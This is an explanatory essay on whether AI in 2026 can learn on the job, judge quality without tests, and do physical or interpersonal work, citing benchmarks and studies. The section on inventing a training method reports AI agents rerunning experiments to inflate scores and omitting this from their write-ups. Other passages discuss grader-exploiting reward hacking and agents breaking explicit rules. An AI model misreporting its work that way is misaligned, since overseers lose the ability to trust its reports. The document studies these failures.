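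Training a model on a new task can make it worse at an old one. Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and its loss is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A moves w to 1, where A's loss is zero. Training on B then moves w to −1, which raises A's loss to 4. A language model has billions of weights, so some setting of them probably works well for both tasks, but training on B alone doesn't favor that setting over one that works only for B.

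Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones, penalising changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, or adding new weights for new knowledge. OpenAI used the first method for InstructGPT, but only in one planned training run. An agent that learned every day would need the same protection during every update, for every skill its users rely on.

The second difficulty is that work provides little feedback. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts at problems with known answers. A manager may comment on an employee's work a few hundred times in six months, and a comment such as "this doesn't sound like us" leaves the employee to work out what to change. Greenblatt thinks people learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting after very few examples. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example,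 but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree that are already narrowing.

Learning on the job also creates a safety problem. Nobody could repeat METR's pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 every week for every customer's version. A customer could unintentionally teach an agent to break rules by approving its results without asking how it got them. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* examines which of today's safety methods would stop working as agents became better at learning.

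Privacy is harder to protect in weights than in notes. A firm can delete a note that contains a client's medical details, but it cannot easily find and remove those details from a trained model. A model trained on several customers' work might also reveal one customer's secrets to another. Keeping separate weights for each customer would prevent this, but it would cost more. It would also sacrifice much of the benefit Patel expects from continual learning, which is that copies of a model doing different jobs could pool what they learn.

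### Methods that learn during use

Some researchers are trying to limit forgetting by changing only a few weights. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues used a model with a large bank of memory slots, where each token activates only a few slots. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions then fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the weights to teach it the same amount. But the model was taught only facts, and most of what an employee learns in six months is harder to test.

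Test-time training changes weights while the model reads. As each stretch of text x_t arrives, the model predicts it, measures its loss ℓ, and takes a small training step:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η ∇ℓ(W_(t−1); x_t).

Here W is the set of weights that may change, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The text needs no labels because the next token is the correct answer, as in pretraining. The updates keep information from earlier text in W after that text has left the context window.

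In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon, Dalal and colleagues tested 3-billion-parameter models that update their weights as they read. These models benefited from longer texts as much as a standard model that could look back at every token, and at 128,000 tokens they ran 2.7 times as fast. The standard model was much better at retrieving exact details from a long text. An agent might therefore learn the general character of a job by updating its weights and keep details such as account numbers in notes.

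As the *Continual Learning Exam* points out, test-time training counts towards continual learning only if the useful changes carry over to later work. A system that discards them after each document loses what it learned, as the model did in Patel's writing sessions. Asawa and colleagues have not yet tested any method that changes weights, so their benchmark results don't show whether one would beat a long context window.

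### Does AI need to learn continually?

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks a system has to keep learning for as long as it acts. Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, founded Oak Lab to build such systems and explained their plans in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a model learns in advance is an approximation that it has to keep correcting from its own experience. They consider synthetic training data "a big mistake". Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

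Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that repeatedly resets a few little-used units in a network so the network can keep learning. The best-known tests of that algorithm dealt with networks that had lost the ability to learn new things, which is a different problem from forgetting old ones. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, but nothing close to that exists yet.

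The big world hypothesis is a good reason to expect that training in advance will never cover every firm's customs. It is a weaker reason to store new knowledge in the weights, because an agent can also learn from experience by revising its notes. People who think context and notes may be enough can cite how quickly models now learn with their weights fixed.

Their best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, which places a system in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. The system has to work out by trial what its actions do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on later levels. OpenAI lists scores of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, slightly above the 98.6% quoted earlier, and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI changed two settings in the scaffold but says the changes were not aimed at this test. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says Astra used its actions more efficiently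 than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Patel's claim that models don't improve with practice is therefore wrong over short periods, at least in games.

A firm differs from a game in ways that matter for learning. A game responds to every move, and the player can try a bad move without doing much harm. An accountant may not find out for a year that a tax return was wrong, and can't file it ten different ways. The rules of a game usually stay the same long enough to learn, and its whole history can fit in a context window or a short set of notes. In a firm, people leave, priorities change, and some of the most useful knowledge is about what particular colleagues want but rarely say.

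*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, partly tests whether AI can learn a job while doing it. Its 134 tasks each keep an agent working for at least 12 hours and take human experts an average of 57 hours. But every task provides rich feedback, so the benchmark does not test how well agents learn when feedback is rare.

How much this matters depends on the job. If a competent temporary worker can take over after reading a handbook and a few old files, an agent with good notes may need nothing more. The case for learning in the weights is strongest where a written handover is not enough, as with Patel's video editors. A fair test would run an agent in one such role for six months, give its notes to a fresh copy of the model, and compare the agent and the copy with a person who had spent six months in the job.

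## Can AI judge quality and priorities when no test can?

Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, and programmers can run a program against its tests, but no such check exists for whether a company should enter a new market, whether a design is good or which research question deserves the next six months. According to one hypothesis, AI's abilities are uneven because models become strong where an easy, reliable check exists and stay weak where quality is a matter of judgment. If so, a model could keep improving on tests without getting much closer to doing most professional jobs, since they involve such judgments.

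### Why training favours work that can be checked

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts and a trustworthy score for each, which mathematics and programming can supply. The results of a business strategy take months or years and depend partly on luck and competitors, and the company never learns how the strategies it rejected would have done. A developer can score the written plan instead, but training then rewards plans the scorer likes, whether or not they would work.

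A check is also useful after training. Suppose a model finds a certain proof in one attempt out of 1,000. In 3,000 attempts, it has a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of succeeding at least once, and a proof checker can pick out the success. If the model writes one excellent strategy in 1,000 attempts, someone has to read all 3,000 strategies to look for it, because no such checker exists.

The hypothesis is hard to test on its own, because mathematics and strategy also differ in other ways. A mathematical problem is usually stated in full, and most of the relevant knowledge is published. A model that does badly at strategy may lack information about the company as well as practice with good feedback.

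### The mathematical results of 2026

AI settled several famous problems in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which held that the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart in a plane grows barely faster than the number of points. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

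In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version in Lean. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new.

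A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that determines how evenly the primes are spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a Lean proof that came via Claude. According to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest set of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult problems with checkable answers.

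These results are strong evidence that models can do original work when a proof can show whether the work is correct. They are much weaker evidence that models can judge which problems matter, because mathematicians had stated all three problems and spent decades establishing that they were important. An AI that has to choose its own problem would have to judge its importance without that help.

### Inventing a training method

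AI research is a good place to look for the limits of what can be checked, since only some of it has a clear score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

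By a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing baseline. But it made training much slower, and part of its gain came from repeated runs rather than the method. After Epoch adjusted for both, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models repeated nearly identical runs, and random variation occasionally produced a higher score. Both models recognised that this would inflate their results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Both models also barely acknowledged the existing work behind their methods. A manager who relied on the write-ups would have thought both projects had succeeded.

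The simplest version of the hypothesis predicts that models should do well on this task because it had a numerical score. But each check required a slow, expensive training run, which gives a model far fewer chances to learn from failure than a unit test does. The score was also noisy enough to reward luck.

GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 failed to match the SDPO paper's results, even though their training data probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Prime Intellect found a related limit when it had agents speed up the training of a model. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best ones combined techniques similar to those in published research.

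### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) removed the score altogether. It took one research question from each of two unpublished papers and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for GPUs. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

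The agents did all the engineering themselves, including repairing GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' early approaches, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and argued that no such method could work. One of the reviewing authors called this argument a "proof by example" fallacy.

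Each agent could also send its drafts to an AI reviewer. The reviewer never accepted a draft in many rounds of revision, and it caught many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again, though both finished with over half of their budget for model use unspent. The models were therefore better at recognising weak research than at deciding what to do about it.

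Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had done the work. They had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. However, the faults were basic, such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. Newer models may do better, but the team could not test Fable 5 as the researcher because Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

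### Choosing experiments

Newer models do much better when the goal is fixed and results come back quickly. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and interpret the results. The model under test described each experiment to a second agent and never wrote code itself. The second agent, which was the same for every model and human, ran the experiment and reported back. The eight tasks included choosing training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one GPU. Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

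The main measure is the compute multiplier,

M = C_expert(s) / C_model(s),

where s is the lower of the two final scores and C is the computation each side needed to reach it. If the expert finishes at a score after 40 hours and the model reached that score after 20, M is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of what the average human attempt cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

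This is good evidence against the claim that models lack research judgment in general. It also fits a more careful version of the hypothesis, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. Their measure of final quality, which ignores the computation used, has risen much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months.

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, predicted the results and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other agents attempted all the experiments, and AI auditors then judged the results. Of 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way that was not obvious.

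Ranking the ideas was harder. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke found no evidence that they were better than the first experiment each model wrote down. Seven papers are too few to rule out a modest benefit, and the AI auditors may have poor taste themselves.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals in four areas of computer science with the work that researchers in those areas went on to do, and the models fell well short. When experts reviewed proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI, the proposals unlike any human paper did worst, which suggests that the gap was not due to models having good ideas the researchers had missed. The AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Models found the directions researchers were pursuing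 more easily than they found workable approaches within them.

### Telling a good proposal from a bad one

A manager often has to choose between other people's plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this kind of choice with proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

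The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the others were close to chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the best on general tests of agents. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points for each model, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

Part of the problem seems to be a habit from instruction tuning. Each proposal responded to a question, and the models often focused on how well it answered that question, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. Swapping the two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

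A small advantage over chance is little help in finding the best of many ideas. If one of 1,024 proposals is clearly the best, it must win ten comparisons in a row to win a knockout tournament. A judge that is right 60% of the time, with independent errors, would pick it with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A judge that is right 77% of the time would pick it about 7% of the time, so experts would also need a better procedure. A proof checker would accept a valid proof every time.

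### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick, a professor who teaches entrepreneurship, looked for these gaps in ordinary work. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. This definition leaves out dealing with people and the physical world, and Mollick notes that it also leaves out most actual jobs. He concludes that Fable 5.2 is almost AGI in this limited sense. He calls it "jagged" because it is often as good as an expert but falls well behind in parts of many tasks.

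Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and need no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments are planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. He stopped before the launch, partly because he feared that it would take customers' money without giving them something of quality. The trial therefore did not test whether the model could run the business.

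Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for a website recreating a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading. The model covered all 35 major works on the list, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked the site himself and with other AI models. But the first version was a joyless 15-week course with tests, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, the model wrote confident interpretations without considering what Auden had said about them.

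The model fixed each fault in minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it had noticed none of them. Its agents had checked facts and reviewed every word, but they had no comparable test for whether the site was enjoyable. These are one user's trials of a few projects, but they agree with Epoch's office-work tests, where Hong and colleagues found models weaker at tasks involving judgment.

### Do experts agree, and were the requests clear?

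Experts disagree about quality too, so it is unfair to expect a perfect score from AI. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers in the safety test agreed only 53% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

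The safety researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. More effort might therefore change the scores of both. Fable 5 improved from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, but most of the models did not improve consistently.

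Reasonable experts may disagree about which of two sound proposals is more exciting, but some failures are not a matter of taste, such as treating a few hand-picked examples as proof that something is impossible.

Mollick wonders whether he caused some of the faults he found by not saying what he wanted. If so, better questions from the model could help. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. But Mollick had asked for a fun and engaging course that did not punish the student, and the first version still had tests. The research agents also broke explicit rules, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Clearer requests would prevent some failures, but a competent worker would have avoided these without further instructions.

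### Turning judgment into a reward

Developers can try to extend reinforcement learning to unchecked work by scoring the work against a rubric. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria the work meets. The reward is the weighted share:

R = Σ w_k g_k / Σ w_k.

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and g_k is 1 if the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric for a research plan gives one point for a clear hypothesis, two for a comparison with the best earlier method and three for enough data. A plan with too little data but no other faults should score 3/6, or 0.5. If the grader accepts a confident paragraph defending the small dataset, the plan scores 1.0. Training then makes such paragraphs more common without improving the research.

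Random mistakes by the grader are a smaller problem than mistakes that follow a pattern. If the grader picks the better of two plans 60% of the time, training needs roughly 25 times as many comparisons as with a perfect grader, because the number needed grows with 1/(0.6 − 0.4)². Developers may be able to collect that many. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, more training teaches the model to exploit it.

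The AI reviewers in the two research projects give some reason for optimism. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer able to judge research reliably could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. But both projects' papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kanke cites research by Ho and colleagues in which language models judging proposals were strongly biased towards approving them.

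The newest commercial models may already show the downside of training towards a grader. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. He finds it very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may differ from the user's purpose. His impression comes from using the model and does not establish how OpenAI trained it, but he describes the failure one would expect from optimising against an imperfect rubric.

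Developers could instead carry out the ideas and train on what happens. Kanke describes projects that run large numbers of proposed experiments and use the outcomes to train models that generate or score ideas. A weak idea that sounds good is more likely to fool a grader than to produce good results. In a study by Si and colleagues that Kanke also cites, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers had carried them out. This approach suits experiments that finish in hours, but it would be slow and expensive for a drug programme or a company's five-year plan.

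AI companies' practice suggests that people still make the largest choices. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that humans make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But a METR risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies, cited by Kanke, found no sign that the companies left research priorities or spending to agents. Both can be true if most of the decisions counted are small, such as which setting to try next within a project, while people decide which projects to fund.

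## Can AI do work that needs a body or a human presence?

Nearly all the tests described so far involve work at a computer. GDPval covers only mostly digital occupations, and the Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients receive as files. The AI managers of the shop in San Francisco and the café in Stockholm needed people to serve customers and make coffee. Most workers do at least part of their job with their bodies, and many deal with other people face to face.

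### How much work is physical

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys what jobs require of workers. In 2025, 14.7% of workers had the option to telework, and workers spent an average of 55.1% of the workday standing. The table adds figures from the bureau's *May the (Labor) Force be with You* (2026) and, for 2024, from an earlier bureau release.

| Requirement | Share of US civilian workers | Year |
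|---|---|---|
| Holding, grasping or turning things by hand | More than 99.5% | 2025 |
| Working in low postures, such as kneeling or stooping | 56.1% | 2024 |
| Driving | 26.7% | 2024 |
| Pushing or pulling with the hands or arms | 20.2% | 2025 |
| Climbing ramps or stairs | 19.6% | 2024 |
| Exposure to heights | 7.8% | 2025 |

None of these figures measures the share of work that needs a body. Some employers require attendance for jobs that people could do from home, so the telework figure makes work look more physical than it is. Hand use is so common that it doesn't distinguish roofers from accountants. The figure for low postures is more informative, because software alone can't kneel, stoop or crouch, and more than half of workers have a job that sometimes requires it. Many of these workers also do paperwork, and desk jobs tend to pay more, so the physical share of wages is probably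 smaller than the physical share of jobs.

Much of this work is neither heavy nor hard for a person to learn. The Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts jobs into five strength levels, from sedentary to very heavy, mainly by how much workers lift and carry and for how long. According to a bureau news release, 88.9% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers need only light strength, and 89.8% need no more than a month of preparation. Yet a robot that could do everything in a laundry would be remarkable. Roboticists call this contrast Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who observed in the 1980s that it was easier to make computers reason like adults than perceive and move like small children.

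### From a language model to a robot model

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, extends a language model to movement. It takes in camera images, an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" and usually the current positions of the robot's joints. Its output is a short sequence of motor commands:

π(a_t, …, a_(t+H−1) | o_t, s_t, ℓ).

Here o_t stands for the images at time t, s_t for the joint positions, ℓ for the instruction, and a_t to a_(t+H−1) for the next H commands. A robot that needs 50 commands a second could receive 25 at once, move for half a second, and then take new images. Some models divide each joint's range into small steps and treat every step as a token. Others start with random numbers and refine them into a smooth movement.

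Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and images, so it can recognize a plate before it is trained to move one. They then train it on demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot remotely while software records the images and commands. The model learns to give those commands a high probability. This is the supervised fine-tuning described in the first section, with movements in place of words. Developers can also let the robot practise, in simulation or in reality, and reward success.

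Robots often combine a vision-language-action (VLA) model with a second model that plans. Google DeepMind (2026) described this arrangement when it released Gemini Robotics 2 in July. A reasoning model talks to people and plans tasks lasting several minutes, and the action models turn each step into movement. One small action model can adapt to an unfamiliar robot body with a few hours of data.

### Why robot data is scarce

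Language models learned from text that people had put on the web for their own purposes, but nobody was recording motor commands during physical tasks such as folding laundry. According to *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), the internet has 10,000 to 100,000 times more text than there is robot training data.

The data is also narrow. A model trained in a few laboratories may learn to rely on their lighting, tables or camera angles. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* cites a drop in success rate from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the surroundings. Other likely causes, according to the paper, are that conditions in use differ from those in the demonstrations and that the models have to be small enough to respond in real time.

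Learning by trial and error is slow on physical robots. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during training. If each attempt took a robot one minute, one robot working without a break would need about ten years, and 100 robots would need about 37 days. Someone would also have to reset the task after each attempt, for example by putting a plate back on the counter.

Simulation avoids most of that cost. In March 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced models trained entirely in simulation that work on real robots without further data. Previously, developers also needed months of human demonstrations after the simulated training. The result makes scarce data seem less likely to be a permanent barrier, at least for picking up and moving objects. Simulators are less accurate for cloth, liquids and crumbling plaster, so they may help less with plastering than with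 warehouse work.

### Touch, speed and recovery

Robots can do some fine work without the sense of touch that lets a person feel whether a key has caught. Many robots lack this sense, and for years it seemed essential for such work. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a roboticist who set a series of everyday challenges and expected some to need force sensors. Robots were completing challenges within months. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, got robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter using only cameras, by training them on more demonstrations. A person typically operates the robot hundreds of times to demonstrate each task. This works for tasks chosen in advance, but a plumber meets a slightly different problem in every house.

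Language models respond too slowly for some physical work. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, estimate that a language model would have to issue about 83 commands a second to keep a legged robot balanced. Without explicit reasoning, the models they tested managed one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. This is why a small, fast model usually controls the joints while a larger one plans. Some jobs also limit the time available for planning, because an agent helping to carry a wardrobe can't stop for ten minutes to think. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that only 53.5% of workers could pause their work in 2025, compared with more than 95% of software developers.

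Recovering from mistakes is difficult for a model because good demonstrations contain few of them. After knocking over a cup, the model sees a scene unlike anything it learned from, so its next command is more likely to be wrong too. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the model has a 0.1% chance of slipping at each. If it recovers at once, slips affect an average of 0.2 steps per task. If it never recovers, they affect an average of about 19, and the robot fails almost one task in five.

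Developers now train AI directly for physical work. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planning model that watches live video for failures such as spills during a task, whereas earlier versions judged success from still images. Cleaning up a spill is harder than spotting one, and The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that a Google DeepMind robotics director thinks true dexterity is a long way off. The director said that people adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots learn far less efficiently.

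### On the Mercedes-Benz production line

Google DeepMind announced its next action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. The best evidence for it comes from two working car plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. There, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. The planning model tracked the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

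This was a real task in a factory, which makes it better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but it was still a proof of concept. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, points out that Google did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials there were or how fast the line was moving. The number of trials matters because with 24 successes in 25, the true success rate could plausibly be from 80% to 99%, while with 960 in 1,000 it would be about 95% to 97%.

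It is also unclear what counts as one success. If the 96% figure applies to each bracket and a container holds ten, the robot would fill about two in three containers without a mistake (0.96^10 = 66%).

Even so, a 96% success rate could be useful. A robot that picked one bracket a minute would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. If a worker could fix each one in two minutes, that would take 38 minutes, and the robot would save most of a shift's labour. A misplaced bracket is also much quicker to notice than an error in a legal memo. But if each mistake stopped the whole line for two minutes, the plant would probably be better off without the robot.

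The trial covered one task, with rigid parts in known places. A person doing this job also notices damaged parts, clears jams, helps at the next station and learns a new arrangement when the car model changes. The published results don't show whether the robot could do any of those things, so they support a claim about sorting parts but not one about replacing a production worker.

### Homes and unfamiliar places

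Homes are harder because each one is different and nobody arranges the objects for the robot. Google has published results for the Apollo humanoid performing some household actions with Gemini Robotics 2, the July model. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects these results from Google's charts.

| Action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
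| Picking things up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Picking things up from a table | 68.4% |
| Picking things up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Handling a ziplock bag | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Using a dustpan | 32% |

The robot used one kind of hand for picking things up and another for the other actions, so small differences between picking up and the rest mean little. The gap between removing a bulb and fitting one is large, and the hands can't explain it because both actions used the same kind. To fit a bulb, the robot must first line up the threads, and a small error there ruins the attempt.

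Gemini Robotics 2.5 does better. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. It reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the kind of task, and movements 20% to 30% faster. If those are relative gains, the largest would raise a 32% success rate to 64%. That is rapid progress for a few months, but still far below what a cleaner's client would accept. Success rates would probably be lower in an unfamiliar kitchen than in these laboratory tests.

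General-purpose language models could also help robots handle unfamiliar settings, because they have broad knowledge that a specialised robot model may lack. Berman and colleagues gave language models control of several robots, mostly simulated. In a simulated kitchen, models that chose each movement of a robot arm's gripper completed between 0% and 5.5% of tasks. They did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model (VLA) and could overrule its proposed movements, but the VLA usually did even better alone. The strongest models did help on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself.

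The researchers also had models steer a four-legged robot through eleven navigation tests, while a trained controller handled its gait. Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, with 54 out of 100. Models had trouble remembering a layout, keeping track of the robot's location and finding a way around obstacles they couldn't see. Work on a building site, which changes every day, requires all three skills.

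A humanoid was the hardest body to control. None of the models could get a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, to stand up from the ground. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) put language models in charge of a simulated G1 for ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, with a margin of error that puts its success rate between about 51% and 70%.

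Better models probably explain part of the difference, but the two results measure different things. Berman and colleagues found that a model's score depended as much on the robot and the method of control as on the model. Success in simulation is also little evidence of how a robot would handle worn joints, wet floors or a child in the doorway. None of these robots worked on a building site, and the evidence is weakest for jobs like roofing, which involve heights, awkward postures and a different layout each time.

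Robots that work among strangers also have to refuse harmful instructions. Alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, Google released a test of hundreds of dangerous requests disguised as ordinary ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for the planning model released in July. Argon reasons about requests, so its score doesn't measure how safely a robot moves.

Robots will also spread more slowly than software, because a company can copy a program to a million computers in a day but has to build each robot. Many of the robots that could run Google's models come from China, and The Next Web reports that the United States has moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots. Companies may therefore keep employing people to do physical work for some time after a robot first learns to do it.

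### Does AI lack the skill to deal with people?

Work with people is even more common than heavy work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 60.8% of workers needed more than basic people skills in 2025, and the other 39.2% needed basic ones. People often confuse three claims about such work, each of which could be true without the others: that AI lacks the skill, that customers prefer a human, and that law or custom requires a person who can answer for the result.

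Persuasion is a good test of skill because sales, fundraising, management and politics all depend on it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more impressive because people gave money rather than just reporting a change of opinion.

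This shows that AI can influence people, but not that it would make a good sales manager or social worker. A donation is a single decision with an outcome that is easy to count, whereas a social worker may need to keep a family's trust for years and tell them something they don't want to hear. Dealing with people also requires a different skill, resisting persuasion. The older models in Anthropic's shop experiment lacked it, and one gave away all its stock.

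Job interviews come closer to a whole piece of office work. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants who spoke to the AI received 12% more job offers, and 17% more of them were still in the job after 30 days. The transcripts suggest this was because the AI drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision.

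### Do customers prefer a human?

In the same experiment, 78% of the applicants who had a choice picked the AI, which suggests that people don't always insist on a human when something important is at stake. However, this was a first interview for a fairly routine job, and weaker candidates were more likely to choose the AI, perhaps because they expected a person to judge them harshly.

The result is the opposite for emotional support. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people AI-written replies and told some participants that a human had written them. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human was responsible. AI wrote the replies in both groups, so this difference can't be due to skill. Participants also tended to choose a human over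 AI when they wanted someone to share their feelings.

The two findings are consistent if the preference depends on what people want from the interaction. An applicant wants a job offer, and the interviewer is a means to it. Someone who has just lost a parent may want another person to care, and a reply with no person behind it can't provide that, however well it is worded. Customers may therefore accept AI much more readily for tax advice, insurance claims and bookings than for counselling or the care of an elderly relative.

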